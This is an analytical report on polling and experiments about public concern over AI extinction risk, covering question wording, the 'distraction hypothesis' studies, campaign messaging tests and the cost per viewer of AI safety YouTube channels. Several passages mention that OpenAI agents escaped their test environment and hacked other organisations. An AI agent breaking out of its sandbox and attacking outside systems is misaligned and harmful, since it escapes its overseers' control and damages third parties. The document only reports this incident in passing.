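Critics of YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 suspected that it had frightened people into saying they were concerned. Before the question about extinction, respondents answered one about AI becoming more intelligent than people and another that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov responded to the criticism by running a new poll of 1,000 people a few days later. It moved the question about a pause to the end and asked about eight other causes of extinction as well as AI. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The 10% who chose that answer were not asked how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions had evidently made little difference.

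People expressed more concern about human extinction when the new poll named a cause. Before mentioning any particular threat, the poll asked how concerned people were about the human race ending for any reason, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. But 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, 53% about a pandemic and 46% about AI. This is illogical, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity fears that humanity will end. People are apparently more willing to express concern when they have a specific threat to picture. The poll also found that 25% were concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, which gives some idea of how many people will express concern about almost anything on a list.

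The new poll also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause, each on a random third of the sample:

| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The pause letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and its critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people answering each version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But in the 3 April poll, 69% had supported a pause when the question included only the letter's warning. About a week later, the same wording got eight points less support. The preceding questions had changed and the letter was no longer fresh news. Either could explain the drop, and both matter when comparing polls from different months.

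Another pollster, Rethink Priorities, found much less worry in the same month. On 14 April, it asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said little or not at all, even though the question covered lost jobs and misinformation as well as extinction. The results probably differ because people can be concerned about something when it comes up without spending any of their day worrying about it. In the same survey, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years.

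Asking people for a probability also creates problems. When Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, meaning that about half of respondents gave that figure or higher. A campaigner and a sceptic could therefore each truthfully cite the figure that suited them. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, which Rethink Priorities published after the extinction statement of May 2023, warns that people may not understand what the different probabilities imply and that their answers may depend heavily on the options they see.

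### Whether voters treat it as a priority

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% made AI one of their top two issues. According to Jain, 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank AI as a top issue, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. The published percentages are rounded, so the true proportions could differ somewhat. Still, voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

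Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without thinking hard about what it meant. Others may believe it but see nothing a member of Congress could do about it. In either case, persuading more people that AI is dangerous might not put much pressure on politicians.

Concern about a more concrete issue, local data centres, grew in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, but both changes could be due to chance. The center also checked how the answers of the 1,241 people who took part both times had changed and found much the same pattern, so a different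 mix of respondents is unlikely to explain the shift on data centres.

Data centres are easier for voters to oppose than existential risk, because they raise questions about electricity bills and noise, and a county board can refuse to allow them. The center's survey had no question about extinction, though, and its last interviews took place on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies, so it can't show how Americans reacted to the rest of that summer. The 73% that Quinnipiac University Poll reported after Coxon's resignation can't show this either, since it measures prompted concern rather than priority.

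### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call the objection about present harms that Gebru and other critics raise the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Nobody took part twice.

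Each experiment had four groups. Three read the headlines and opening lines of five stories: one group's were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May and June they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

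The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and the control group. Brackets show the range of each scale, and an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February (1–5) | May (1–10) | June (1–5) | June (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | | +0.25* | +0.31 |
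| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 | | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 | | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all were false, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by chance.

The five extinction headlines raised readers' ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as a campaigner would hope. This is equivalent to 28 in every hundred readers moving up one point and the others not changing, which is a fair amount for five headlines. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

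If warnings about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the rows on immediate harm would contain negative numbers. The only negative number is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. A critic could reasonably have cited it at the time, but the larger June experiment didn't repeat it. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for June are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about a technology makes all its dangers easier to believe.

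Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is the best on the subject, but they report only what participants thought shortly after reading, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. Participants also read five warnings in a row with no reply from a sceptic, which few newspaper readers would do.

The rating scales don't measure how institutions divide limited attention. A participant can rate extinction higher without rating bias or job losses lower, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a Senate committee has to choose the topic of its next hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, concludes that the experiment is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses the result alongside the work of Domínguez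 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Swoboda and colleagues challenge the institutional version of the argument. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. They concede that technology executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could certainly distract from present harms. But they observe that companies' public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. They also think OpenAI's agreements restricting what people could say covered every kind of harm, which would be odd if the company were using extinction as a diversion.

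Answering the institutional question requires evidence from budgets, hearings and laws, and there is little of it. Biden's 2023 executive order addressed both kinds of harm, but a single order can't show how research grants were allocated or how regulators spent their time.

### Articles, videos and focus groups

The Observatory has also tested individual warnings. In 2023 it asked people about extinction before and after they read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. This method can show whether an audience has understood a message, but it tends to overstate the message's effect. Someone who has just watched such a video will naturally mention AI when the same researcher asks again what could cause extinction. They may also guess which answer the researcher wants. A convincing test would need a comparison group that watched something else, and a second round of questions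 weeks later.

Other researchers have used comparison groups. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of short texts. Four of the packets described two types of AI system, either in language that made them sound human or in plainer terms. A fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, contained articles about severe, large-scale dangers. The researchers can compare the changes between packets, which removes any effect of answering the same questions twice.

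The researchers included doomsday as a secondary topic to test whether a single reading session could measurably change opinion. They chose alarming articles because earlier work suggested that these could influence how people see AI. The experiment would be more useful to campaigners if the researchers interviewed participants again some weeks later, since one reading session is not much like following the news for a year.

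In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran dial tests to find out which messages about AI people like. In these tests, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story in support of "safety guardrails" that worked with all four groups. The story opens with present problems (jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy), moves on to the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment and hacked other organisations, and only then turns to future catastrophes.

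The tests began a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, so campaigners evidently saw its value quickly. But focus groups are small, and participants hear one another's opinions. A dial records whether they like a sentence, not whether they will believe it next month or vote differently because of it. Because the story begins with jobs and children, it is also hard to tell from its success how much the part on catastrophe contributed. Listeners may have approved of guardrails before they got that far.

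*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives the same advice, arguing from survey data that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health. It accepts that AI might cause extinction, but argues that policymakers in a democracy respond to public pressure and that concrete harms are a better source of pressure than a remote catastrophe. The Annenberg figures on data centres support this. Anton Leicht's objection to a broad coalition also applies, since pressure over concrete harms may produce laws that do little about an AI system nobody can control.

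Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study were already much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about extinction didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. A campaign could therefore probably start with jobs and then explain the risk of extinction without losing its audience's interest in jobs. Nobody has yet tested whether the order matters by randomly assigning people to see one message or the other first.

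### The price of attention

Donors also want to know how much awareness their money buys. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to work this out for YouTube channels about AI safety in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They complain that effective altruists rarely calculate the value of AI safety projects, although the movement began with the idea of comparing costs and results. Videos seemed a good place to start because their view counts are public.

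Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × length of video × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is a weight for the quality of the audience, Qf for how faithfully the video explains its subject, and Qm for how close the video's message is to the one they want people to hear. They divide the result by what the channel spent.

If a 20-minute video costs $8,000 to make and gets 100,000 views, and people watch 40% of it on average, it produces 800,000 viewer-minutes, or 100 per dollar. Multiplying by weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 would give an adjusted figure of 75 per dollar.

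All three weights are matters of judgement. If each could be off by a factor of two, the final figure could be off by a factor of eight, which might be enough to reverse the order of many channels. Abramovitch gave Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, a high rating after asking about 50 people who their favourite creator on the subject was. All of them mentioned Miles first. But people with a favourite AI safety YouTuber are not typical members of the public, and they may favour a creator who teaches things that a newcomer would find too difficult.

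The weights matter less for some channels. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, came eighth both before and after the adjustment, because it spent more than all the others combined. Costs can also be hard to establish. A reader calculated that a short film had earned about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, but didn't know what the film-maker had spent and used the film's $20,000 prize as the cost.

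Chen works on Manifund, a platform that helps fund such videos, and the authors' newsletter mentions possibly running a fellowship for video creators at a venue called Mox. Mox soon used the figures to advertise a paid, three-month fellowship for 20 people, claiming that each dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes and calling this remarkably efficient compared with most awareness campaigns. Chen disclosed Manifund's interest, and wanting to know whether one's projects work is a good reason to measure them. But the people who would run more of these projects also chose the measure that made them look cheap.

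Other readers objected that the formula counts viewing time but not changes in what viewers believe or do. This is the most serious weakness. At 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, it costs about eight cents for one person to watch ten minutes. If one viewer in a hundred becomes lastingly worried about AI, each convert costs about $8. If only one in ten thousand does, each costs about $830. Abramovitch and Chen's data don't show which rate is closer to the truth, and a channel whose audience was already convinced might create no new awareness, however many minutes people watched.

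To estimate the missing number, a researcher could pay a random half of several thousand people to watch a popular video about extinction from AI, show the rest a video about something else, and ask everybody the Observatory's open question three months later. Multiplying the difference between the two groups by the number of ordinary viewers would still overstate the video's effect, since people who choose to watch a video about extinction are more likely to be worried already.

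### No study isolates a single organisation

None of these surveys and experiments isolates the effect of LessWrong, CSIS or any other single organisation on public awareness. Hoes and Gilardi used headlines that imitated typical news. The Observatory's surveys record what Americans think without tracing where they got the idea, and Abramovitch and Chen measured how long people watched each channel, not whether it changed their minds. The Observatory's tests of particular articles and videos come closest, but an article's effect on people asked to read it for a study differs from its publisher's effect on public awareness across the country.

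Part of the difficulty is that these audiences are small relative to the national population. LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users in 2025. If all of them had been American adults who first heard about AI risk there, awareness in the United States would have risen by about 1.6 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 26% would require about 7,300 people in each of two groups, nearly 25 times as many as the Observatory surveys. CSIS's AI podcast has an audience of at most about 40,000 by the only available estimate, so national polls would not detect the change even if it persuaded every listener.

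So people who merely visited LessWrong in a given year can account for only a small part of the rise in the Observatory's figures. If the forum had a larger effect, it came through readers who went on to write books, run laboratories or talk to reporters. Surveys of the public are a poor way to trace this indirect effect, because someone who first heard of the danger from Hinton or a YouTube video cannot know where Hinton or the video's maker came across the idea.

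For CSIS, a smaller experiment would be more informative than any national poll. CSIS could offer a private briefing on loss of control over AI to a random half of the congressional offices that asked for one, and brief the rest six months later. In between, it could ask staff in all of these offices which AI risks they thought Congress should address. With a few hundred offices, only a large effect would be detectable, but the experiment would cover the officials CSIS most wants to reach, and it would be clear which offices had been briefed.
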